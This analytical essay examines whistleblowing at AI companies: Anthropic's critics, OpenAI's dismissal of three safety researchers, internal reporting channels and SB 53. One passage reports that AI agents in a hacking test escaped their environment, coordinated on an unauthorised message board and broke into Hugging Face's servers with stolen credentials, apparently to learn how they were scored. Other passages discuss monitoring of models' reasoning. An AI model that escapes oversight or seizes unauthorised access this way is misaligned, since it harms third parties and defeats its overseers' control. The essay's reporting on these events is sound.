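A more modest version of the sceptics' argument is harder to answer. Whether or not the warnings helped Anthropic, punishing the people who made them would have badly damaged the company. Dismissing Hubinger in September would have confirmed Coxon's accusation in front of a huge audience, just as bankers were preparing the offering. Even a company that disliked criticism would probably have left Hubinger alone.

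Some invented figures illustrate how much publicity affects what outsiders can infer from a company's treatment of a critic. Suppose an outsider initially thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be open or closed to criticism. An open company would leave a critic like Hubinger unpunished 95 per cent of the time. A closed one, with a share offering approaching and the public watching, might do so 80 per cent of the time. Learning that he kept his job should then raise the outsider's estimate that Anthropic is open only from 50 to about 54 per cent. If an obscure engineer had made the same criticism in an ordinary month, a closed company might have left her unpunished only 30 per cent of the time, and learning that she kept her job would raise the estimate to 76 per cent. Her case would be far more informative, but outsiders are far less likely to hear about it.

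### Anthropic on the five questions

Anthropic does fairly well at hearing the criticism. Coxon's posts reached the chief executive, who discussed their substance at length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gave three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He also outlined legislation to limit how fast companies could let AI improve itself, which partly meets Coxon's objection to private companies deciding alone. The company has also sought criticism without a scandal to prompt it. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team's duties include finding the company's own safety mistakes, and a member of that team once asked readers of a public forum what Anthropic should do differently. The team member promised to read every answer but warned that they would probably not reply,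 in case they revealed something private, so outsiders cannot tell which answers made a difference.

It is also unclear whether Coxon's resignation or his colleagues' statements affected any decision. Amodei's essay came out only four days after the resignation, and such a plan usually takes longer to prepare. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and he gave faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face as his reasons. The resignation may have hurried him or made the essay blunter. But the one commitment Anthropic made alone was to admit evaluators, and METR had already been reviewing its risk reports for a year. METR estimated that in October, the month after Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace", Anthropic was progressing at twice the earlier rate. Amodei could truthfully reply that he had asked for a coordinated slowdown and never promised that Anthropic would slow down alone.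 This means that Anthropic's critics cannot expect the company to slow down until its rivals do.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. It would help to know what would persuade him of this, because his own alignment lead says the company is not clearly on track to have a plan, and that evidently did not persuade him.

Anthropic does best on whether employees can criticize it safely. Hubinger and Marks criticized their current employer under their own names, which none of the OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had felt able to do. Coxon left by choice and kept everything he had already earned. By contrast, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers only weeks later. Still, those who spoke out at Anthropic included the leaders of two teams, and junior staff may not feel as safe.

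None of this required much sacrifice from Anthropic. METR's access exposed the company to some embarrassment but delayed no product that we know of. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and its refusal to meet the Pentagon's demands early in 2026 was certainly expensive. But that refusal was the leadership's own choice, and a company can make sacrifices for its leaders' principles while being unwilling to make them for an employee's objection.

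Anthropic improved its contracts in 2024 and tolerated its critics in 2026, under the same chief executive. Two years is a short time in which to judge whether this pattern lasts, and the company has acquired public shareholders since Coxon left. Tolerating critics has also been easy for its leaders so far, because the best-known ones mostly shared their view of the danger. It would be harder if a junior engineer said publicly that a particular Anthropic model was not ready for release when Amodei was sure that it was.

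## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

About three weeks after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three called this a pretext and said OpenAI was punishing them for speaking up about safety or for working closely with outside researchers. Nobody disputes that Korbak and Balesni talked a good deal to outsiders, or that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. The disagreement is over whether they broke rules that OpenAI applies to everyone, and whether that is why they lost their jobs.

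### The break-in at Hugging Face

Korbak thinks OpenAI fired him because of work that began with the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents escaped from the test environment and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers, where they looked for information they needed for a task. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

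METR knew this because OpenAI had let it and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records. Ordinary outside testing would have missed the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that external testers have often seen a model only shortly before its release, whereas this incident arose much earlier in development. The argument seems right, though Apollo had an interest in making it, since it tests AI models and wanted AI companies to admit its staff.

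Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation. Investigators who work from a company's records need someone to tell them which records exist and what they mean, so his job involved telling outsiders things that OpenAI had not told the public. This made it unusually easy for him to break a confidentiality rule, and for someone to accuse him of breaking one.

The dismissals also came soon after two public promises. On 12 September, Sam Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea and that OpenAI would expand it. About two weeks later, Greg Brockman, the company's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), Amber Scorah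 and the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner say the dismissals came two days after the signing. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

### What OpenAI told each of them

Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, where he helped write the company's safety strategy. He says the head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. He says nobody told him what he had done wrong or when, or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

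OpenAI's public account of why it dismissed Korbak is unclear. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three employees, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the company as saying that the mishandling went beyond the three employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that the mishandling included that work. The two statements can both be true, and they leave open whether Korbak's conversations with METR were the main reason for his dismissal, a minor one, or no reason at all.

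Balesni, who helped found Apollo Research in 2023, also took part in the Hugging Face investigation. Much of his other work concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If people can read and trust this reasoning, a property researchers call monitorability, they have some chance of catching a model that is planning something harmful. Monitorability has been declining in the most advanced models. Balesni was trying to get rival companies to jointly commit to preserving it, which he could hardly do without talking to people outside OpenAI.

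He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. He says he coordinated the work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

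Balesni shared materials, and the disagreement may be about who was entitled to decide what was sensitive. OpenAI has a weak case if his managers saw what he was sending and agreed to it, but it could reasonably object if he edited the documents himself and nobody checked them, however careful he was.

Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and coined the term "pacing" that *Pacing the Frontier* made popular. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove it, but IT did not, and she could not remove it herself. Her mail program mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she clicked on a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and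 asked IT again to remove her access.

Wang's account is the easiest of the three to check, because her requests to IT and her message to the executive should have left dated records at OpenAI. If the records support her account, dismissing her for that email alone would be far too harsh. But OpenAI says all three broke its policies more than once, so it may have had other reasons for dismissing her. It disputed the researchers' version of events without saying which of these details it rejected.

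Rumours have circulated about the reasons for the dismissals. On 1 September The Information published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. The three researchers say that they were not the source and do not know who was, and that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard a rumour that somebody had shared a memo for the board, but they say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they could not answer it. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) repeats early reports that some material may have gone to an outside safety organisation, but OpenAI has not said what the material was, who received it, or which policy sharing it would have broken.

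### The letter of 8 October

The three published a four-page letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on Thursday 8 October. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, on the grounds that these bodies were responsible for overseeing safety. They did not ask for their jobs back. They asked OpenAI to

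1. keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and not use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping METR or giving auditors much less access;
2. preserve the monitorability of its models, and not go ahead with developments that reduce it further while safety still depends on it; and
3. publicly reaffirm that employees may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with external safety organisations.

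They also asked for the letter to circulate widely inside the company. Their main worry, they wrote, was that colleagues had become afraid to do things that had been a normal part of the job until the previous week. Nobody could tell what was allowed, they said, "if conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal."

In a memo to staff, which OpenAI says it circulated on Wednesday, the day before the letter appeared online, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In a statement posted on X on Friday, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said of the researchers that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".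 It also said that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work required a high degree of trust.

OpenAI's agreement with the third recommendation is in some tension with its claim that the policies were clear. If employees already knew how they could work with outside organisations, there would be little need to set it out. Korbak and colleagues say the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its policies for it "in real time". OpenAI could answer that the rules for dealing with evaluators needed work, but the three had broken other rules that were clear. That may be so, but the answer would be more convincing if the company named one of those rules.

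As worded, both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI refers to policies, while the three researchers mostly say that they kept to the company's norms "as they stood at the time". In many offices, a written rule requires approval for any document that leaves the building, but nobody asks for it when sending a routine draft to a trusted partner. An employee who follows that custom breaks the policy but does the same as everyone else, so she and her employer can give different accounts that are both true.

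Agreeing with the recommendations also required little of OpenAI. Altman had already promised evaluators more access, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had already said that he wanted to prevent a race towards models nobody could monitor. Koch notes that two days after Pachocki said this, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's documentation describes as harder to monitor. Evidence that OpenAI had listened to the second recommendation would have to be a model or technique that it delayed or gave up as a result.

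In their opinion article, Koch et al. think that the public should not take OpenAI's word about the dismissals either. They point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. Other incidents emerged later, involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites, and OpenAI kept at least one quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman conceded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. Although Koch et al. are campaigners who help AI whistleblowers, the record they describe does give OpenAI a motive, since an employee who helps outsiders understand its failures can greatly embarrass it, but it does not show that the company invented a breach.

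Their neatest charge is that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for doing so. This proves less than it seems to, because a company can sincerely want outside evaluation and still insist on deciding who says what, just as a bank can admit government examiners without letting every clerk send them whatever she likes.

### Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister

OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for a similar reason in spring 2024, over the safety document he had sent to outside researchers. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that when he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. It is surprising that OpenAI would consider this confidential, since it had publicly given its Superalignment team only until July 2027 to learn how to control superintelligent systems.

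OpenAI disputes Aschenbrenner's account, and thezvi pointed out that the details come from Aschenbrenner himself. Aschenbrenner says he was dismissed instead of getting a second warning because he had already been warned over a memo to directors. If he is right, he may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may still have punished him more severely because he had gone to the board.

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, had opposed erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, accusing her of discriminating against a male colleague. The case did not involve confidential information. She told The Wall Street Journal that the accusation was "absolutely false", while OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. These statements give an outsider little basis for judging who is right. Opposing erotica does not make a person less likely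 to discriminate, and a company that wanted to be rid of her could have chosen many other accusations.

In two and a half years, OpenAI dismissed five people who had raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups, each time citing something else as the reason. But raising concerns is part of the job for its safety and policy staff, so almost anyone it dismisses from those teams will have raised some recently. The list would be damning if the company seldom dismissed other people for comparable conduct, but outsiders do not know how often it does.

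### Why information rules make a good pretext

An AI company has good reasons for strict rules about information. The records of the Hugging Face attack presumably included working techniques for breaking into other people's computers. An executive's inbox may contain medical details, legal advice or plans to lay people off. If a company never enforced its rules, its employees would soon ignore them, and its critics would rightly call it careless.

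Rules about sensitive information also make it easy to get rid of a critic. Busy people often break them, by forwarding a slide or discussing work in a restaurant, so a manager who looks for a violation will usually find one. The company decides what counts as sensitive, and it can refuse to give details on the grounds that they are sensitive too. The employee cannot fully defend herself without describing the documents she is accused of mishandling. Safety researchers who work with outside groups are especially exposed, because they have more chances to make a real mistake and are more likely to annoy their managers.

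A company can also have a bad motive for punishing a genuine breach. Suppose that twenty employees sent internal material to outsiders without approval last year. Seventeen were helping customers or suppliers, and the company gave each a warning. The other three were talking to safety organisations, and the company dismissed them. The company's statement about the three would be accurate, since they did break the rule, but it would still have punished them for their dealings with safety groups, unless their material was much more sensitive than the others'.

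Several kinds of evidence would help to distinguish honest enforcement from a pretext.

| Evidence | Honest enforcement | Pretext | Known about the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of other staff | Same penalty for the same act | Lighter penalty for people who are not critics | Nothing |
| Reasons | Written at the time, naming the rule and the act | Vague, oral or changing | Korbak says he got nothing in writing |
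| Timing | Inquiry starts when somebody finds a breach | Inquiry starts after criticism | OpenAI has not said when or why it began |
| Chance to reply | Company puts each allegation to the employee | Company decides first | The three say OpenAI never mentioned the memo |
| Independent review | Somebody outside management reads the file | Management judges its own case | None publicly known |

Whether OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same policies equally is the most informative test, and the one outsiders are least likely to see. OpenAI could publish an anonymous summary of how many employees it found breaking those policies over two years and what it did in response.

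Written reasons matter because an employer cannot easily change them later. An employer may have decent motives for saying little to newspapers about people it has dismissed, such as protecting their privacy or avoiding a lawsuit, but those motives do not explain why it would say so little to the people themselves. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not.

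The timing of the dismissals, which has impressed critics, is consistent with either revenge or a four-week investigation of a leak. METR's report and The Information's article both appeared around the end of August, and the dismissals came about a month later. The White House accord fits the theory of a calculated pretext rather poorly, because a company that cared only about appearances would not have dismissed METR's main contact two days after promising to work with evaluators. The date suggests either that OpenAI thought the violations were serious or that somebody there was very angry.

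An independent review would do the most to settle the matter, because the reviewer could read the confidential documents and publish only her conclusions. OpenAI has arranged such a review before, when it hired a law firm to examine Altman's 2023 dismissal. That review faulted the directors for not giving Altman a chance to respond, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni make much the same complaint about their own dismissals. The Safety and Security Committee, to which they addressed their letter, would be an obvious body to commission a review.

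The public evidence supports the conclusion that OpenAI handled the dismissals badly, but not that it made up its reasons. Wang's dismissal is the hardest to justify if her account is complete. Whether Korbak's and Balesni's were justified depends on what they sent, to whom, and who had approved it. Whether the law protected any of them is a separate question, and none of the three is publicly known to have sued.

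The dismissals have a chilling effect whichever side is right. An engineer who still works at OpenAI cannot see the investigation file. She knows that a colleague whose job was to talk to METR was dismissed, apparently for how he did it, and that nobody will say what he did. If she is sensible, she will talk to METR less. OpenAI may have had excellent reasons for all three dismissals and still have frightened her by keeping those reasons secret. That is a failure even if OpenAI did not intend to silence anyone.

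It is unclear how many of her colleagues feel this way. Forlini described a debate on social media and inside the company. Wang said people at the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three, and urged employees to take a stand. The coverage that week mentioned no collective protest like the letter that brought Altman back in 2023. Employees may have been afraid to organise one, or managers may have told them enough to persuade them that the dismissals were fair.

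### Four outside assessors

The dismissals did not end OpenAI's work with METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR as one of four organisations that will send people to work inside the company. The others are Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. (On the same day, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state calls a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.)

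The arrangements are narrow. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the methods used to align and control them. They will examine training, tests and the models OpenAI uses internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review how well the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The assessors publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

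Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withholds something from Apollo's team, readers should at least be able to learn that the assessment was incomplete. OpenAI's old exit agreements, by contrast, had required departing employees to keep the agreements' conditions secret.

The three had feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR or give auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, but the fear about access partly came true. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He thought that OpenAI had picked credible partners for valuable investigations and deserved some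 credit for acting voluntarily. But OpenAI said that the agreements fulfilled the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and this looked to him like a retreat from the pledge.

There is no good evidence that the dismissals caused this. OpenAI may have always meant to start cautiously, and a company about to admit outsiders to its most sensitive research has some reason to begin with short visits. OpenAI let in both METR and the organisation that Balesni had helped to found, so it probably did not dismiss him out of simple hostility to such groups. It may have objected to an employee deciding for himself what to tell them.

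The November announcement includes protocols for discussions between assessors and employees, for settling disputes and for publication. The next person in Korbak's position should have a clearer idea of what she may say, but she will still have to be willing to say it. Apollo's six visitors can ask for any record within their agreed scope, but they need someone at OpenAI to tell them which records are worth asking for. An employee who believes Korbak lost his job for being helpful may answer their questions accurately and volunteer nothing.

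## Reporting channels and whistleblower laws

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all say they have an internal policy for staff to report dangers or wrongdoing. Since January 2026, California has also required the largest AI developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel and forbidden them to punish staff for certain disclosures. An employee who is the only person to have noticed a problem usually needs such rules more than thousands of petitioners, who can manage without them.

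### From the hotline to the board

OpenAI has published the fullest account of what happens to a report. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) distinguishes misconduct, which mostly means breaking the law or a company rule, from AI safety concerns, which include any sincere worry that a product could harm people. Staff can raise both with the Compliance team or through the Integrity Line, a hotline that Compliance runs.

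Suppose the engineer with nine days left before a release works at OpenAI and uses the hotline. She doesn't have to give her name. The company says it cannot identify her from the hotline's data, and its staff can send her questions through the hotline without learning who she is.

If an employee reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge her report within two business days. After a check for conflicts of interest, an internal team gathers documents, interviews the people involved and decides whether anybody broke a rule. She should get an update within 30 days. The company may tell the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious. In some cases, such as harassment, it may contact her again about a month after closing the case to ask whether anyone has retaliated against her.

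OpenAI promises less to someone who reports a safety concern. Its compliance team consults experts on whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can end the review if it concludes that they are, or take the concern to senior executives, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It sets no deadline and promises only to tell that person when the review is over.

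One reason to treat safety differently is that whether a model is safe enough is often a matter of judgement that a compliance officer can't settle. But the reviewers mainly check who is deciding and what they know, not whether they are right. If the responsible executives have read the engineer's evidence and want to launch anyway, the reviewers may have nothing left to do. The review may also finish after the launch.

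The wording of an OpenAI employee's report could affect how the company handles it. OpenAI counts an intentional breach of its safety policies as misconduct, but lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling catastrophic risks, among safety concerns. An employee who writes that her managers deliberately skipped a test is more likely to get a formal investigation than one who writes that the test was too weak.

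Anthropic's published policy is narrower. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the company handles other misconduct under unreleased policies. The initiative is a non-profit led by Karl Koch, who co-wrote the article criticising OpenAI's October dismissals. Anonymous reports go through an outside company's software to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president. This helps when a report names the officer, but almost any breach of the scaling policy would reflect on him to some degree.

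### Five companies compared

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it kept its policy private because the policy applied only to employees. The same is true of most staff policies, but people considering a job at xAI might also want to know how the company handles employees' concerns.

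In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) scored the policies from 0 to 10 on about thirty points, including these:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for covered people to find | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Anonymous two-way reporting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Impartial person receives reports | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Separate route for reports about executives | 7 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
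| Feedback within three months | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Company measures whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's revision came later and would presumably raise some of these scores. The companies were good at letting people report but poor at saying what would happen next. Google ranked first among them with 4.9 out of 10, yet AIWI's *AI Companies* cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that put Google in the bottom three. Both results could be right, since 4.9 is a low score.

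The scores also depend partly on trusting what companies report. Anthropic's policy was not public then, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) relied largely on the company's description of it in a survey. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for protecting staff who go to the press after other channels fail. OpenAI's 2026 policy mentions such protection only in an appendix for the European Union, and elsewhere lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

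Meta's case shows that a company's policy can reveal little about its conduct. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called Meta's policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Meta used an arbitration clause in the contract of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, to stop her promoting her book criticizing the company. At a public event in London, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

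Companies' governance grades in the 2026 index reflect their legal structure as well as whistleblowing. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F.

None of the five companies publishes figures on how many people use its channel or what happens to them afterwards, though Anthropic gave METR some information informally during a review. In a study of 70 Dutch firms, 54 per cent published whistleblowing statistics, according to AIWI. A low number of reports would be as ambiguous as a lack of visible critics, so it would be more useful to know how many of the people who filed reports still work at the company a year later.

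There is some evidence that AI company staff distrust internal reporting channels. AIWI found in interviews that many current and former insiders did not know about or understand their company's system. One respondent to its survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation", and a former insider said managers would automatically learn who had taken the whistleblowing training. AIWI campaigns on this subject and probably hears more from worried people than from contented ones. A company could easily check whether its own staff distrust its system by surveying them anonymously and publishing the answers.

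### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024, six weeks after OpenAI dropped its exit terms, whistleblowers from the company complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. SEC rules forbid anyone to impede people who want to report securities violations to it. A letter to Sam Altman from the Office of Senator Warren (2024) lists the whistleblowers' charges. They said that OpenAI's agreements

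1. banned disparagement without exempting reports to the SEC;
2. required the company's consent before anyone gave confidential information to federal authorities;
3. demanded secrecy about agreements that themselves broke securities law; and
4. made employees give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The exit release that Vox published supports the last charge but not the one about consent, because it let people give information to government agencies. The whistleblowers were probably describing other agreements or earlier versions. Transformer reports that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators.

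OpenAI had told senators that its employee handbook permitted reports to any government agency. In her letter, Warren asked which would prevail if the handbook conflicted with a signed agreement. She also asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had penalised anyone who made one. OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy that October but did not publish any figures.

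As of December 2026, no SEC action against OpenAI over the complaint is publicly known. The SEC may still be investigating, since it can do so for years without disclosing it. A public ruling on whether the agreements were illegal would have helped employees of other companies, but the complaint has not produced one.

### What California protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the first American state law with whistleblower protections written for AI companies. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), written for staff at these companies, explains that developers with revenues above $500 million a year have extra duties.

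SB 53's new protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injuries caused by a model that has escaped control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring. An engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities is probably covered, but a contractor or a salesperson who overhears her is not. Other employees have to rely on an older California law that protects reports of illegal conduct, including violations of SB 53.

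One of the act's two grounds for protection is that the employee has reasonable cause to believe the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys over $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

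The act's standard is broader than De George's requirement that the product will do harm, because a risk can count as the danger. A two per cent chance of a million deaths seems material in any ordinary sense of the word, though it is unsettled how a court would read it. But the act excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so a Google employee who feared what the Pentagon might lawfully do with Gemini could not use this ground, however many deaths she expected.

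The other ground is that the company has violated the act's transparency rules. This ground may be more useful, because the act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. In 2024 Jacob Hilton complained that an AI company could ignore its own testing rules without breaking any law. A large developer in California now breaks the law if it ignores its framework, and an employee can report this without having to predict a catastrophe. But companies still write the frameworks themselves, and the Future of Life Institute found that some lacked numerical thresholds or clear decision-making authority. Vague commitments are hard to violate, which leaves employees with less to report.

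The law protects a safety employee who reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another safety employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or independent evaluators.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send the reporter monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. Under the quarterly rule, directors eventually see a safety concern, but the engineer's model could have been on sale for almost three months by then. AIWI found that OpenAI's 2026 policy promised neither monthly updates nor quarterly reports to directors, although the company may provide both without saying so.

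An employee who sues must first show that her disclosure probably contributed to the penalty. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the penalty anyway for legitimate reasons. This makes a pretext harder to defend, because the company has to do more than name a rule she broke. A judge can issue an injunction while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding. If she wins, the judge can order the company to pay her legal fees. The section on retaliation does not mention back pay or damages, but it preserves any remedies available under other California laws.

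Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the act with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell employees their rights. Internal reports need that protection because, as AIWI points out, the US Supreme Court has ruled that the main federal law on securities whistleblowing does not protect people from retaliation if they report only to their employer. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees, which should be the first official data on how often AI staff use such a law.

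### Washington and Brussels

A federal law would protect people outside California. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) explains that under the bill, employees could report a dangerous flaw to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay. The bill's sponsor, Chuck Grassley, argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage AI staff from talking to the government. The Office of Senator Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee in charge of the bill to support it.

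PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the bill as still in committee, where it was sent on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The European Union protects more people. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders as well as current staff. In November 2025 the AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, opened an online channel for people who work with AI providers. They can report suspected breaches of the Act anonymously (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026), then follow the case and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). But the directive covered reports under the AI Act only from 2 August 2026, so the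 channel's users lacked full legal protection for its first eight months (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025).

EU law can also protect a person who goes to the press. According to OpenAI's appendix for Europe, she may be protected if she has already reported the problem and nobody acted in time, if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if she expects that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the loss of evidence. An engineer in Dublin with nine days left and evidence of a breach of EU law might be able to call a newspaper under these rules. SB 53 would not protect a colleague in San Francisco who did the same.

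### SB 53 and the October 2026 dismissals

The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang show how the Californian law would work in a disputed case.

| What SB 53 requires | Publicly known | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer | OpenAI qualifies | Nothing important |
| A covered employee | All three worked on safety | Their formal duties |
| A disclosure of catastrophic danger or of a violation | Two of them took part in the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack | What each of them reported |
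| A protected recipient | Korbak talked to METR; Balesni says he kept managers informed | Whether anyone reported a danger to a manager or the government |
| A link to the penalty | Balesni says OpenAI objected to his talking to outside groups | Who decided, and what they knew |
| No sufficient independent reason | OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information | The investigation file, and how OpenAI treated similar breaches |

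All three were probably covered employees. Balesni's work on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning is close to the risk the act addresses of models deceiving their developers, though OpenAI might argue that he studied that risk but wasn't responsible for managing it.

The list of recipients is a greater obstacle. METR is neither a government authority nor one of Korbak's managers, so SB 53 would not protect him for what he told it, even if he had warned it of a catastrophe. This gap is odd because the act also requires large developers to describe how they use outside organisations to assess catastrophic risks, and those organisations need help from employees.

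Balesni is in a better position if he told his managers what he told outsiders. But he was trying to persuade companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, and such a proposal may not disclose a specific danger. Wang's message to the executive whose email she had opened disclosed her own mistake, so she would need to point to some other report. The letter they published on 8 October cannot help any of them on this point, because OpenAI had already dismissed them.

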